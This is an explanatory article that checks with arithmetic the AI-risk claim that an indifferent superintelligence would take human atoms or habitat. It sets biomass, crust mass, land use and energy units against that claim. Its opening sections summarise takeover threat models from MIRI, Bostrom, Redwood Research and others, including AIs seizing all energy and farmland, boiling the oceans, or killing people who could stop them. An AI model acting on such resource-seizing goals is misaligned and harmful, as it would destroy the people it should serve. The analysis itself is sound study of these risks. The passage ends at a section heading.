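# How much of Earth's matter, land and energy humans and other living things hold

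## The question of bodies or habitat, and the units needed to answer it

People make up part of Earth's living matter, occupy part of its land, use part of each year's plant growth, and run their economies on a flow of energy mostly from fuel. Ecologists, geographers and energy statisticians estimate these quantities for purposes such as tracking the carbon cycle or forecasting electricity demand.

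The estimates also bear on a claim about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect that an AI far more capable than people would kill them without ill will, by collecting resources for a goal that gives human survival no weight, for or against. Such a system is an indifferent AI. The best-known statement of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California: the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". MIRI's *The Problem*, published on its website in February 2025, repeats the line as a slogan and compares people to crabgrass on a construction site, where the builders have nothing against the crabgrass.

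Whether the claim holds depends on much besides physics, including whether anyone could build such a system and whether its goals would leave people out. But part of the claim concerns matter and energy, and that part can be checked with arithmetic.

### Bodies and habitat

Taken literally, the slogan describes a machine that takes people apart and builds something from the pieces, but the argument around it also covers what people need to live. MIRI's list of matter and energy that an AI could put to other uses begins with air, sunlight, water and food, and ends with the human body. MIRI also warns that fast-growing machinery could give off enough waste and heat to make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. People could therefore die of hunger or heat even if nothing had any use for their atoms.

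An AI could kill people by taking their bodies, or by taking or ruining their habitat, meaning the land, water, air, food supply, sunlight and range of temperatures they need to live. Most written versions of the claim are about habitat. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the danger arises because human survival requires scarce resources, and give the example of AIs that harvest all available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an AI that maximises some good other than the one people live on, paperclips in the stock example, diverts all energy and materials to it and leaves people with none. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the example of a planet whose surface is covered by datacenters and energy infrastructure. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal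 Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which solar panels earn more than crops in one region after another, food runs short, and within a few years of the end of agriculture most of the remaining people have died of hunger or other side effects of the machine economy.

Bodies get less attention than habitat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) remarks in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources". Some statements are broad enough that they could refer to either bodies or habitat. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources".

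An objection can defeat the claim about bodies without defeating the claim about habitat. If human bodies held a negligible share of the useful atoms on Earth, that would count heavily against the slogan taken literally, but it would not help people who had lost their farmland. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that an AI with a very slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere, but house the survivors in a shelter.

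An AI might also kill people because they could stop it or build a rival. MIRI and Redwood Research both rightly treat this as a separate cause of death, since measurements of matter and sunlight can't show how likely it is.

### What makes a resource worth taking

Whether a resource is worth taking depends on how much of it there is, how much effort it takes to extract, what substitutes are nearby, and how soon the taker can get it.

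Quantity here means the amount in a form that the taker can use. Bostrom notes that a resource's value depends on its uses, which depend on the available technology. Uranium was used mostly to colour glass and glazes until physicists learned to split its atoms. He argues that with mature technology, almost any kind of matter or energy could serve almost any goal, so an advanced AI would count many more things as resources than people do.

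Even a plentiful resource isn't worth extracting if extraction uses more than it yields. Seawater contains a lot of gold in total, but the concentration is only a few parts per trillion, and nobody mines it at a profit. Bostrom accepts that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for agents that can't do it easily. He also expects it to become much easier as technology improves, so a resource that isn't worth extracting today may be worth extracting later.

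Substitutes are most important when the resource is plain matter. An atom of iron works equally well whichever deposit it came from, and a builder who needs sand will dig it from a nearby pit rather than grind up bottles. An assessment of any element in a human body should therefore check what else nearby contains it, and in what concentration and chemical form.

Energy sources also differ in how soon they can be used. A stack of dry logs can burn tonight, while a dam that will deliver far more energy takes years to build. This difference may hardly matter to a patient agent with no rivals. Redwood Research names two situations in which it would matter: the AI is in effect impatient, so that it counts a month's delay as a serious loss, or several AIs are racing to build industry and cannot agree to slow down. Impatience alone does not end acquisition, however. Bostrom finds that if an agent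 discounts the future at a steady rate, the present cost of a distant expedition shrinks by the same factor as its present value, so there is no date after which the agent would stop acquiring resources.

These tests work better for things that somebody takes, such as atoms, fuel, land and sunlight, than for the climate. A large enough industry heats the air as a by-product, whether or not anyone wants the air itself. An indifferent AI would take bodies or farmland only if it had a reason to, but it could make the Earth too hot to live on if it had no reason to limit its industry.

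### Gain against cost of access

A common objection to the whole claim is that an AI could get resources more easily elsewhere. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that such systems can easily get the computing infrastructure and energy they need without interfering with people, and that in the long run this will probably be even easier in outer space. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) responds to an earlier version of the objection from the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

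They answer that an agent able to harvest both places doesn't need to choose. Suppose a distant deposit yields a million units of energy after subtracting all the energy spent to get it, and a nearby field yields five units but takes one to access. An agent that works both ends up with 1,000,004 units, so the deposit gives it no reason to give up the field. It would leave the field alone if access took more than five units.

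The paper proves a version of this in a simple model. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of what it assigns to the state of each one:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there, so the region can matter only for the resources it supplies to plans elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it returns any resources it borrows and also produces new ones, as a solar panel generates more energy than was used to make it. They prove that if a cheap lunch in the region would supply the means for a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise reach, every optimal plan takes something from the region. A further theorem covers an agent that is not quite indifferent. It still takes from the region whenever the improvement elsewhere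 is larger than the most that the region's own state could be worth to it. The size of the gain matters for such an agent, which is one reason researchers dispute how little an agent would give up by sparing people.

The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something, which could be sunlight on an empty desert. In the paper's worked example the agent does take almost everything in the region, but there it can harvest one unit in every region at every step, and only the final state counts. Work in one region therefore never slows work in another, and there is no penalty for delay.

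A real machine cannot be in two places at once. If the agent has only one, and a day's work yields four units in the field but forty at the deposit, the field is safe until the agent can build a second machine for less than four units. What the agent gives up to use the field must therefore include whatever the same equipment would have yielded in its best other use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this would not protect the biosphere, because sunlit land covered in plants is so rich in energy, but that is a judgement about quantities and does not follow from the theorem.

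The calculation should also include income that depends on leaving people alone. The economist Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that an acquisitive AI with a lasting monopoly over humanity would gain more by living off what people produce than by plundering them. MIRI replies that such trade lasts only until the stronger party finds something more efficient, citing the fate of surplus horses after the automobile. They disagree about the value of human work, which is separate from the value of human atoms or of the land people occupy.

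### Units

The quantities run from grams to the mass of the Earth's crust, so they are easiest to write as powers of ten. The exponent counts the zeros, so 10^6 is a million, 10^9 a billion and 10^12 a trillion. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing means subtracting them. It is easy to underestimate the gaps between these numbers, since a million seconds is about eleven and a half days and a billion seconds is nearly 32 years. When a source gives a figure as "on the order of 10^8", the true value may be three times higher or lower.

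Biomass, the mass of living things, can be measured as wet mass, which includes water, dry mass, which excludes it, or carbon mass, which counts only the carbon. A fresh 200-gram apple contains roughly 170 grams of water and 30 grams of dry matter, of which about 13 grams is carbon. Ecologists usually use carbon mass to compare very different organisms. In their 2018 census of life on Earth, quoted in Harvard's BioNumbers database, Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo give the reason that carbon mass does not depend on water content. The usual unit is the gigatonne of carbon (Gt C), a billion tonnes.

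Joules measure energy, and watts measure power, the rate at which energy flows. One watt is one joule per second, so a 2,000-watt kettle uses 360,000 joules in three minutes. The longer it runs, the more joules it uses, but its power stays at 2,000 watts. For the world economy, the convenient units are the exajoule (EJ), which is 10^18 joules, and the terawatt (TW), which is 10^12 watts.

The difference between energy and power is one example of the difference between a stock, which is an amount that exists at one moment, and a flow, which is an amount per unit of time. Six tonnes of logs in a shed are a stock, and the tonne of new wood that nearby trees grow each year is a flow. Someone who burns two tonnes a year uses the new tonne and takes another from the shed, so the logs last six years. After that, they can burn only one tonne a year.

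Statistical agencies tend to report energy in exajoules a year, while physicists give sunlight in watts. To convert, start with the number of seconds in a year:

365.25 × 24 × 3,600 ≈ 3.156 × 10^7 seconds

One terawatt kept up for that long delivers

10^12 × 3.156 × 10^7 = 3.156 × 10^19 joules, or about 31.6 EJ

Dividing exajoules a year by 31.6 therefore gives terawatts. The world uses about 600 EJ a year, or about 19 TW. Electricity statistics also use the terawatt-hour, which is an amount of energy but is easily mistaken for a rate. A country that generates 1,000 terawatt-hours in a year has an average output of about 0.11 TW, because a year has 8,766 hours.

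| To turn | into | do this |
|---|---|---|
| gigatonnes | kilograms | multiply by 10^12 |
| gigatonnes of carbon | gigatonnes of carbon dioxide | multiply by 3.67 |
| square kilometres | square metres | multiply by 10^6 |
| kilowatt-hours | joules | multiply by 3.6 × 10^6 |
| terawatt-hours | exajoules | multiply by 0.0036 |
| exajoules a year | terawatts | divide by 31.6 |

### Two mistakes that spoil comparisons

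One mistake is to divide a stock by a flow and forget the unit of time. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, a square metre of land receives on the order of 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold on the order of 10^8 joules of chemical energy. Dividing the second figure by the first gives ten days, so the living matter holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight provide. Without the unit, the result could be misread as meaning that living matter holds ten times as much energy as sunlight provides, which is true only over a single day. Over a year, the same square metre receives about 3.7 × 10^9 joules of sunlight, some 37 times what the living matter holds.

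A stock can be compared with a flow by giving the answer as a length of time ("about ten days' worth of sunlight") or by adding up the flow over a fixed period. A short period suits an agent in a hurry, but it also makes the stock look larger relative to the flow than a long period would.

The other mistake is to divide carbon mass by total mass. A 70-kilogram person contains about 13 kilograms of carbon, so dividing that by the full weight of an identical twin would make one twin appear to be 18 percent of the other. The mistake is easy to make with published tables because biologists report living things in carbon, while geologists and engineers report rock, concrete and steel at full weight. Carbon makes up about 18 percent of a human body but closer to a quarter of freshly cut wood, so no single conversion factor corrects the result afterwards, and both figures have to be on the same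 basis before the division.

Deciding between bodies and habitat takes measurements of:

- the mass of all human bodies, beside that of all living things and of the Earth's crust (stocks, in gigatonnes);
- the land that people use, and what they use it for (a stock, in square kilometres);
- net primary production, the plant matter that photosynthesis adds in a year after the plants' own respiration, and the share of potential growth that people harvest, burn or prevent (flows, in Gt C a year);
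- human energy use and the sunlight that reaches the Earth (flows, in terawatts);
- the fuel and raw materials in human bodies and in other living things (stocks, in joules and tonnes);
- the waste heat at which the Earth becomes too hot for people, and how soon a growing industry would produce it (watts per square metre, and years);
- the cost to an AI of sparing people or their habitat (a share of its resources, or a delay).

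## How to weigh human bodies against all life and the Earth's crust

The total mass of human bodies is easier to estimate than most large quantities on Earth, because governments count people and doctors weigh them. Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, needed the total in order to compare how far people and animals travel. They took about 8 billion people at an average of about 54 kilograms:

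8 × 10^9 × 54 kg ≈ 4.3 × 10^11 kg, or 0.43 Gt

They give an uncertainty of 0.02 Gt in either direction. The figure is wet mass.

An average of 54 kilograms sounds low because most people picture an adult, but about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. If those children average 27 kilograms and everyone else averages 63, the mean is

0.25 × 27 + 0.75 × 63 = 54 kg

Using the 70-kilogram adult of medical textbooks, a common shortcut, gives 0.56 Gt, about 30 percent too much. Older estimates tend to be slightly low. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), a census of living things, uses 50 kilograms per person, also averaged over adults and children.

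Comparing people with trees and bacteria means converting wet mass to carbon mass. Bar-On and colleagues treat carbon as half the dry mass of living things in general. If water makes up 70 percent of a body, dry matter makes up 30 percent and carbon 15 percent, so humanity holds

0.43 × 0.15 ≈ 0.065 Gt C

Bar-On and colleagues give 0.06 Gt C for humans, which fits a slightly smaller population and a slightly lower weight per person. Using the often quoted carbon share of 18 percent for an adult would give nearly 0.08 Gt C. There is a real disagreement about the human body here, but it hardly matters when comparing humans with all life, because the total for all life is much less certain.

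### How ecologists count all life

Because nobody can weigh the biosphere directly, Bar-On and colleagues drew on hundreds of studies, many of which extrapolate from samples. Researchers measure how much of an organism lives at sample sites, then work out how that amount varies with something already mapped worldwide, such as temperature, ocean depth or distance from shore. They use that relation to estimate the amount in places nobody has sampled, and add up the whole map.

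Plants are the best-measured group. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization collects each country's figures for forest area and biomass per hectare. Satellites provide a separate estimate by measuring features such as tree height, and field crews measure trees on the ground to work out how those features relate to biomass. The two estimates agree fairly well.

For microbes in the sea, biologists count the cells in water samples from different depths, multiply by the volume of water at each depth, and then multiply by the carbon in a typical cell. With round numbers, 100,000 cells per millilitre in an ocean of 1.3 × 10^24 millilitres makes 1.3 × 10^29 cells. At 10 femtograms of carbon each (a femtogram is 10^-15 grams), they hold

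1.3 × 10^29 × 10^-14 g = 1.3 × 10^15 g, or 1.3 Gt C

If the true carbon content is twice the assumed one, the answer doubles. An error in the cell count has the same effect, and the errors multiply.

For this reason Bar-On and colleagues give uncertainty as a factor. They usually combine independent estimates with a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms so that one very high estimate cannot dominate. If three methods give 4, 8 and 16 Gt C, the geometric mean is 8 Gt C. The base-2 logarithms of the estimates are 2, 3 and 4, with a standard deviation of 1 and a standard error of 1/√3, or 0.58. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 for a 95 percent interval gives 1.13, and 2^1.13 is about 2.2. The result is 8 Gt C with a 2.2-fold uncertainty, a range of 3.6 to 18 Gt C.

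| Group | Carbon (Gt C) | Uncertainty | Range (Gt C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 1.2-fold | 375–540 |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10-fold | 7–700 |
| Fungi | 12 | 3-fold | 4–36 |
| Archaea (single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria) | 7 | 13-fold | 0.5–90 |
| Protists (mostly single-celled, such as amoebas) | 4 | 4-fold | 1–16 |
| Animals | 2 | 5-fold | 0.4–10 |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 20-fold | 0.01–4 |
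| All life | 550 | 1.7-fold | 320–940 |

The range for bacteria extends higher than the range for plants, so the ranking is not quite certain. Bar-On and colleagues put the probability that plants outweigh every other kingdom at about 90 percent.

Humans account for 0.06 Gt C of animal biomass. Antarctic krill, a single species of small crustacean, accounts for about 0.05 Gt C, as do all the world's termites combined. Fish account for about 0.7 Gt C. The land holds about 470 Gt C of living matter and the ocean only about 6, although the ocean covers 71 percent of the Earth's surface. Most of the remaining living matter is microbes deep underground or beneath the seabed.

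### Why the total has fallen since 2018

The estimate for deep microbes has changed most. About 90 percent of the bacteria in the 2018 census live in deep aquifers, in rock or below the seafloor, where drilling is expensive and samples are few. Estimates for the seabed had already dropped about a hundredfold in the years before the census. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, then used newer work, including a survey of life beneath the continents, to cut bacteria and archaea together from about 80 to about 30 Gt C. With the other groups unchanged, the total becomes

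450 + 30 + 12 + 4 + 2 ≈ 500 Gt C

Rosenberg and colleagues give about 200 Gt for bacteria and similar microbes. This is consistent with an estimate of 30 Gt of carbon if their figure is wet mass, since carbon would then make up 15 percent of it.

Microbes nearer the surface have less effect on the total. Bacteria on land and in the sea, excluding the deep ones, hold only about 9 Gt C, so doubling them would add less than 2 percent to total biomass. Fungi, which live largely in soil, would add about 5 percent if their mass were at the top of its estimated range. Soil also contains a great deal of carbon in dead plant and animal remains. Elhacham and colleagues leave it out because it isn't alive, and counting it as biomass would make humans' share look several times smaller than it is.

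Elhacham and colleagues convert the revised total from carbon to dry mass by multiplying it by 2.25, a factor based on the carbon content of leaves, stems and roots in different types of vegetation. They then multiply dry mass by 2.0 to get wet mass. Fresh leaves weigh about 3 times their dry weight and fresh stems 1.9 times, but the factor is close to the stem ratio because there is far more stem than leaf.

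500 Gt C × 2.25 ≈ 1,100 Gt dry

1,100 Gt × 2.0 = 2,200 Gt wet

People therefore make up 0.06 of 500 Gt C, or about 0.012 percent of living carbon. The original total of 550 Gt C gives 0.011 percent, so the microbe revision barely changes the share. People's share of wet mass is higher, at 0.43 of 2,200 Gt, or about 0.02 percent, because human bodies hold more water and less carbon for their weight than wood does. Dividing humanity's wet mass by life's dry mass would wrongly give 0.04 percent.

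Some of the biomass in the census is barely active. Stems and tree trunks make up about 70 percent of plant biomass, and the deep microbes can take thousands of years to replace themselves. Excluding both lowers the total to roughly 180 Gt C and raises the human share to about 0.03 percent.

### Mammals since 1850

People make up a large share of the total mass of mammals, and most of that share is recent. The Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) summarises a study by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, who estimated the mass of every mammal species back to 1850. The mass of wild mammals on land and in the sea fell from about 200 million to 60 million tonnes. Whales and other marine mammals account for most of the loss, falling from about 130 million to 40 million tonnes.

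Over the same period, humanity grew from around 50 to 420 million tonnes. According to the Daily Maverick (2025), Greenspoon and colleagues attribute this eightfold rise partly to population growth and partly to better nutrition and changing lifestyles, which made the average person about 30 percent heavier. People and domesticated mammals together now weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes, so the domesticated mammals weigh about 680 million. Their mass has increased about fivefold, which implies about 135 million tonnes in 1850.

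| | 1850 (million tonnes) | Share | Today (million tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 13% | 420 | 36% |
| Domesticated mammals | 135 | 35% | 680 | 59% |
| Wild mammals | 200 | 52% | 60 | 5% |

The present-day shares match those Our World in Data publishes from Greenspoon's data. The drop in wild mammals' share from about half to 5 percent also agrees with Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025).

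Greenspoon's group estimated the present-day mass of wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes. Santini and colleagues used local population densities and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) repeated the calculation and found that about 85 percent of that mass came from ten species, with populations far above what specialists accept. The reply is persuasive, but the dispute makes little difference to the human share, which falls from 36 to 35 percent if the extra 35 million tonnes are added.

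Biomass before farming is much harder to estimate. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all mammals held about 0.04 Gt C before people wiped out many of the large species, compared with about 0.17 Gt C now, mostly in livestock and people. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* objects that this baseline comes from a single 2008 estimate whose author made only modest claims for it, and that journalists and campaigners have largely ignored the uncertainty. Bar-On and colleagues also warn that such values are very hard to estimate, so the fourfold increase is best treated as a guess.

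### What happened to the plants

Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the mass of plants has fallen by about half since before civilisation. They cite a worldwide count of trees and a comparison of today's plants with those that would grow if nobody used the land. Nobody measured the forests of 10,000 years ago, so the estimate depends on models of what would grow without people. Elhacham and colleagues also report a halving, from about 2 trillion tonnes of dry mass to about 1 trillion.

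People have removed about 450 Gt C from the world's vegetation by clearing forests, cutting timber and grazing animals. That is roughly 7,500 times the 0.06 Gt C in the bodies of everyone alive. Crops have replaced very little of the lost carbon. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all cultivated crops hold about 10 Gt C, or 2 percent of the carbon in plants.

Elhacham and colleagues cite the same source for crops but give 0.01 trillion tonnes of dry mass. Ten gigatonnes of carbon should be about 0.02 trillion tonnes of dry mass, so they may have used the carbon figure without converting it. This possible error doesn't change their conclusions.

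### The crust, the ocean and the air

The crust is Earth's rocky outer layer, above the denser mantle. Geologists have drilled through only a small part of it, so they find its mass by working out how thick and dense it is.

Most of the evidence for the crust's mass comes from seismic waves. Their speed depends on the rock they pass through, and it increases sharply at the bottom of the crust. Seismologists time waves from explosions or earthquakes at a line of detectors, then calculate the wave speed in each layer and the depth of each boundary. They estimate each layer's density from the wave speed, using a relation found by measuring known rocks. Multiplying each layer's thickness by its density and adding the results gives the crust's mass under each square metre.

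In *A reference Earth model for the heat producing elements*, Huang, Chubakov and colleagues (2013) calculated the crust's mass in 64,800 cells, each one degree of latitude by one of longitude, to work out how much heat its uranium, thorium and potassium give off. Because seismic surveys leave gaps, especially in Africa, South America, Antarctica and Greenland, they averaged three models of crustal thickness. The average thickness of the continental crust is 35.7 kilometres in the model based on seismic waves that bend through the deep layers, 34.8 in the one based on waves that travel along the surface, and 32.7 in the one based on satellite measurements of gravity. The mean of the three is 34.4 kilometres, and the same method gives 8.0 kilometres for the crust under the oceans.

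Readers can reproduce the mass of each type of crust by multiplying its area, thickness and density. Continental crust, including the parts under shallow seas, covers about 2.1 × 10^14 square metres, and oceanic crust covers about 3.0 × 10^14. Both have an average density of about 2,850 kilograms per cubic metre.

Continental: 2.1 × 10^14 × 34,400 × 2,850 ≈ 2.06 × 10^22 kg

Oceanic: 3.0 × 10^14 × 8,000 × 2,850 ≈ 0.68 × 10^22 kg

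Huang and colleagues estimate the crust's total mass at (2.73 ± 0.48) × 10^22 kilograms, about half a percent of the Earth's mass.

Newer models have changed the figure only slightly. *Reference Models for Lithospheric Geoneutrino Signal* (Wipperfurth, Šrámek and McDonough, 2019) compares three, which put the mass of the upper continental crust between 6.3 and 7.0 × 10^21 kilograms. The definition of a continent makes a larger difference. An older study put the average thickness of continental crust at 41 kilometres, partly because it left out the thinner crust at the submerged edges. Any figure between 2 and 3 × 10^22 kilograms is reasonable for the whole crust.

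The ocean takes a similar sum. It covers 71 percent of the Earth's surface, or 3.6 × 10^14 square metres, to an average depth of about 3,700 metres, and seawater weighs about 1,030 kilograms per cubic metre:

3.6 × 10^14 × 3,700 × 1,030 ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 kg

Air thins out with height, so multiplying a depth by a density doesn't work. The pressure at the ground already measures the weight of all the air above it. Average surface pressure is about 98,500 pascals, slightly below the sea-level value because much of the land is high up. Dividing by the acceleration of gravity gives about 10,000 kilograms of air over every square metre:

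(98,500 / 9.81) × 5.1 × 10^14 ≈ 5.1 × 10^18 kg

### The things people have made

People have also dug up rock and metal and built with it. Elhacham and colleagues estimate that human-made objects still in use weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes in 2020, mostly concrete and the sand and gravel under roads and buildings. The mass was growing by about 30 billion tonnes a year and doubling about every 20 years. That growth equals about 72 kilograms a week for each person, more than the average person weighs.

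The total mass of human-made objects comes from records of materials entering and leaving the economy. The calculation adds each year's new materials and subtracts objects that were demolished or discarded. It leaves out mine waste and soil that builders dug up but never used.

Their best-known result is that the mass of human-made objects overtook that of all living things in about 2020, give or take six years. That date compares objects still in use with dry biomass. Including discarded objects moves it to about 2013, while comparing objects still in use with wet biomass moves it to about 2037.

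*Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2025) puts the technosphere's mass at about 1 trillion tonnes, roughly half of it buildings and a third transport infrastructure. It reports long-run growth of over 3 percent a year. If growth has continued at the rate in Elhacham's study, the total in late 2026 is about 1.3 trillion tonnes, though this is an extrapolation.

The uncertainty is larger than the 6 percent that Elhacham and colleagues report, because their figure covers only one set of accounts. In *Quantifying material stocks in long-lived products*, Streeck, Baumgart and colleagues (2025) compared 32 studies that used different methods. They found that for broad categories, such as all the world's buildings, the highest estimate was in most cases up to 2.4 times the lowest.

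The World Economic Forum's *Somebody finally measured humanity's impact on Earth. And here's the answer* (2017) gives a much bigger total, about 30 trillion tonnes, because it includes soil and sediment that people have disturbed. Galbraith and colleagues point out that these make up most of the total. The article also describes a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide as a third of the 30 trillion, when it is about 3 percent.

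### How the choice of comparison changes the answer

All the comparisons below use the same 8 billion people. Carbon is compared with carbon, and everything else is at full weight.

| Human bodies compared with | Mass of the comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All mammals | 1.16 Gt wet | 36% |
| All animals | 2 Gt C | 3% |
| Human-made objects in use | 1,100 Gt | 0.04% |
| All life, wet mass | 2,200 Gt wet | 0.02% |
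| All life, carbon mass | 500 Gt C | 0.012% |
| The air | 5.1 × 10^6 Gt | 8 parts in 10^8 |
| The ocean | 1.4 × 10^9 Gt | 3 parts in 10^10 |
| The crust | 2.7 × 10^10 Gt | 2 parts in 10^11 |

Human bodies' share of the total ranges from more than a third to two parts in a hundred billion, depending on what they are compared with. Most of the uncertainties in the inputs are tiny compared with that range. Of the ratios here, only the one for animals is uncertain by ordinary standards, because a fivefold error in the animal total puts people's share anywhere from 0.6 to 15 percent.

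Rock, water and air are the substitutes for human bodies as plain bulk matter, so they are the relevant comparison when asking whether an AI would want human atoms. A conservationist has good reason to compare people with other mammals, which compete with them for land and food, but that comparison has no bearing on this question. Earth's crust contains about 3.4 billion tonnes of material for each person. All 8 billion human bodies together weigh as much as a cube of granite about 540 metres on a side.

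One fair objection is that most of the crust is deep and hot, so it is hardly available to anyone in a hurry. Counting only the top metre of the land removes that problem. Land covers about 1.5 × 10^14 square metres, and if a cubic metre of soil and loose rock weighs about 1,500 kilograms, the top metre weighs

1.5 × 10^14 × 1 × 1,500 ≈ 2.2 × 10^17 kg

Human bodies make up about two parts in a million of that smaller mass. This is 100,000 times their share of the whole crust, but they are still negligible as a source of bulk matter.

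Digging would not need new technology either. Galbraith and colleagues cite an estimate that machines already move about 320 Gt of rock, soil and sediment a year, which equals the combined weight of humanity about every 12 hours. An AI that needed finished materials could use the objects people have made, which weigh some 2,500 times as much as people do. The world's cars weigh about 2 Gt, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, or nearly five times as much as all people.

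Total mass is the wrong measure for anything unusually concentrated in bodies, so fuel and scarce elements need separate calculations. Even an AI that had a use specifically for living matter would find about 5,000 tonnes of it for every tonne of human, with around nine-tenths of its carbon in plants. If it harvested living things in bulk, it would take mostly forests, grassland and crops, and people would lose their habitat long before their bodies made any difference to the harvest.

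## How to measure the land people use

The Earth's surface area is about 510 million square kilometres (km²), of which about 149 million is land. According to the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, glaciers and ice sheets cover around a tenth of the land. Most studies of land use leave out the ice, and often the lakes, and work with a total of about 130 million km².

Farming statistics are usually in hectares. A hectare is the area of a square 100 metres on a side, so 100 hectares make one square kilometre and 100 million hectares make one million square kilometres.

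### Three counts of the land in use

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) collects land-use figures from governments by questionnaire. FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) gives 16 million km² of cropland and 32 million km² of permanent meadow and pasture in 2023. Forest covered 40.5 million km². Deserts, glaciers, bare ground and built-up areas made up the remaining 41.5 million km².

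People use only some of the forest. UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows forests remain under pressure FAO report shows*, which summarises FAO's 2025 forest assessment, reports that countries manage about 12 million km² of forest mainly for production and a further 6 million km² for several purposes. For built-up land, FAO's *The State of the World's Land and Water Resources* (2025) gives 0.71 million km² of urban area in 2015.

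Two groups of researchers have tried to account for all land uses together. *Framing and Context* (Arneth, Denton and colleagues, 2019), the opening chapter of the IPCC's report on land, estimates the share of ice-free land each use took up in about 2015. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) maps land use year by year. The table gives their figures beside FAO's, in millions of km².

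| | FAO (latest year) | Arneth and colleagues (2015) | Matej and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 16 | 16 | 15.7 |
| Grazing land | 32 | 48 | 47.1 |
| Used forest | 18 | 29 | 19.9 |
| Built-up land | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| All used land | 67 | 94 | 84 |
| Share of the total | 51% | 72% | 64% |

The three counts nearly agree on cropland. They disagree about forest and grazing land because they define them differently.

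Arneth and colleagues count all forest as used except primary forest, which has no clear sign of human activity. FAO's newer figures give nearly the same result: 41.4 million km² of forest minus 11.8 million of primary forest (FAO 2025) leaves 29.6 million. This method counts a forest as used even if loggers cut it 80 years ago and nobody has touched it since. Matej and colleagues count much of the remote forest as wilderness and put open woodland under grazing. The difference between the two forest figures explains almost all of the gap between 64 and 72 percent.

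### Which definition gives which share

Published figures for the share of land that people use run from about 1 percent to more than 70 percent. Most of that spread comes from the definition of use. Adding up the categories of Arneth and colleagues, from the heaviest use to the lightest, gives almost the whole range:

| Land counted as used | Running total, share of ice-free land |
|---|---|
| Buildings, roads and other infrastructure | 1% |
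| Plus cropland | 13% |
| Plus intensive pasture | 15% |
| Plus extensive pasture | 34% |
| Plus savannah and shrubland that people use | 50% |
| Plus plantations and other used forest | 72% |

It is therefore consistent to say that people have built on 1 percent of the land, farm a third of it and use nearly three-quarters of it. *Summary for Policymakers*, by Arneth, Barbosa and colleagues, gives a likely range of 69 to 76 percent for the share of land that people use directly in any way.

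The share also depends on the total a study divides by. FAO's 48 million km² of farmland is 37 percent of ice-free land, 32 percent of all land and 9 percent of the Earth's surface. Writers describe both of the larger shares as "about a third", so it helps to check which total each source used before comparing them.

Even cropland includes some land without crops, because FAO counts fields that farmers are resting and fields they have put under grass for up to five years. FAO's *Land statistics and indicators 2000–2021* gives 1.65 million km² of resting land and 1.44 million km² of temporary grass in 2021, together about a fifth of all cropland. Crops grew on the remaining 12.7 million km² or so, which is about 10 percent of ice-free land.

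### Lightly grazed land

The hardest land to classify is dry grassland, savannah and scrub where animals graze sparsely or only occasionally. A herder may bring cattle through once a year, and the land may look the same the year after the herder stops coming. There is a great deal of this land, and whether to count it as used is partly a matter of judgement.

Arneth and colleagues estimate that grazing land covers 37 percent of ice-free land. Intensive pasture, which they define as having more than 100 animals per square kilometre, makes up only 2 percent. Extensive pasture makes up 19 percent, and savannah and shrubland in use make up another 16. Excluding all grazing land, people use 35 percent of ice-free land. Adding intensive pasture raises the total to 37 percent, adding extensive pasture raises it to 56, and adding savannah and shrubland raises it to 72. The estimate for all grazing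 land is also uncertain, with a range of 30 to 47 percent. The difference is about 22 million km², more than all the world's cropland.

Matej and colleagues include 15 million km² of grazing land beyond what governments report to FAO. This extra land is open woodland and land they could not assign to another use. They counted it because animals might graze there. Without it, their total for used land falls from 64 percent to about 53 percent.

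Whether to count lightly grazed land as used depends on the purpose. A biologist looking for undisturbed ecosystems should count it, since even a few cattle can change which plants survive. It matters much less for measuring the land that supports people, because light grazing yields little food per hectare. FAO's narrower figure of 32 million km² suits that purpose better, and cropland alone gives a useful lower bound.

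### How the maps are made

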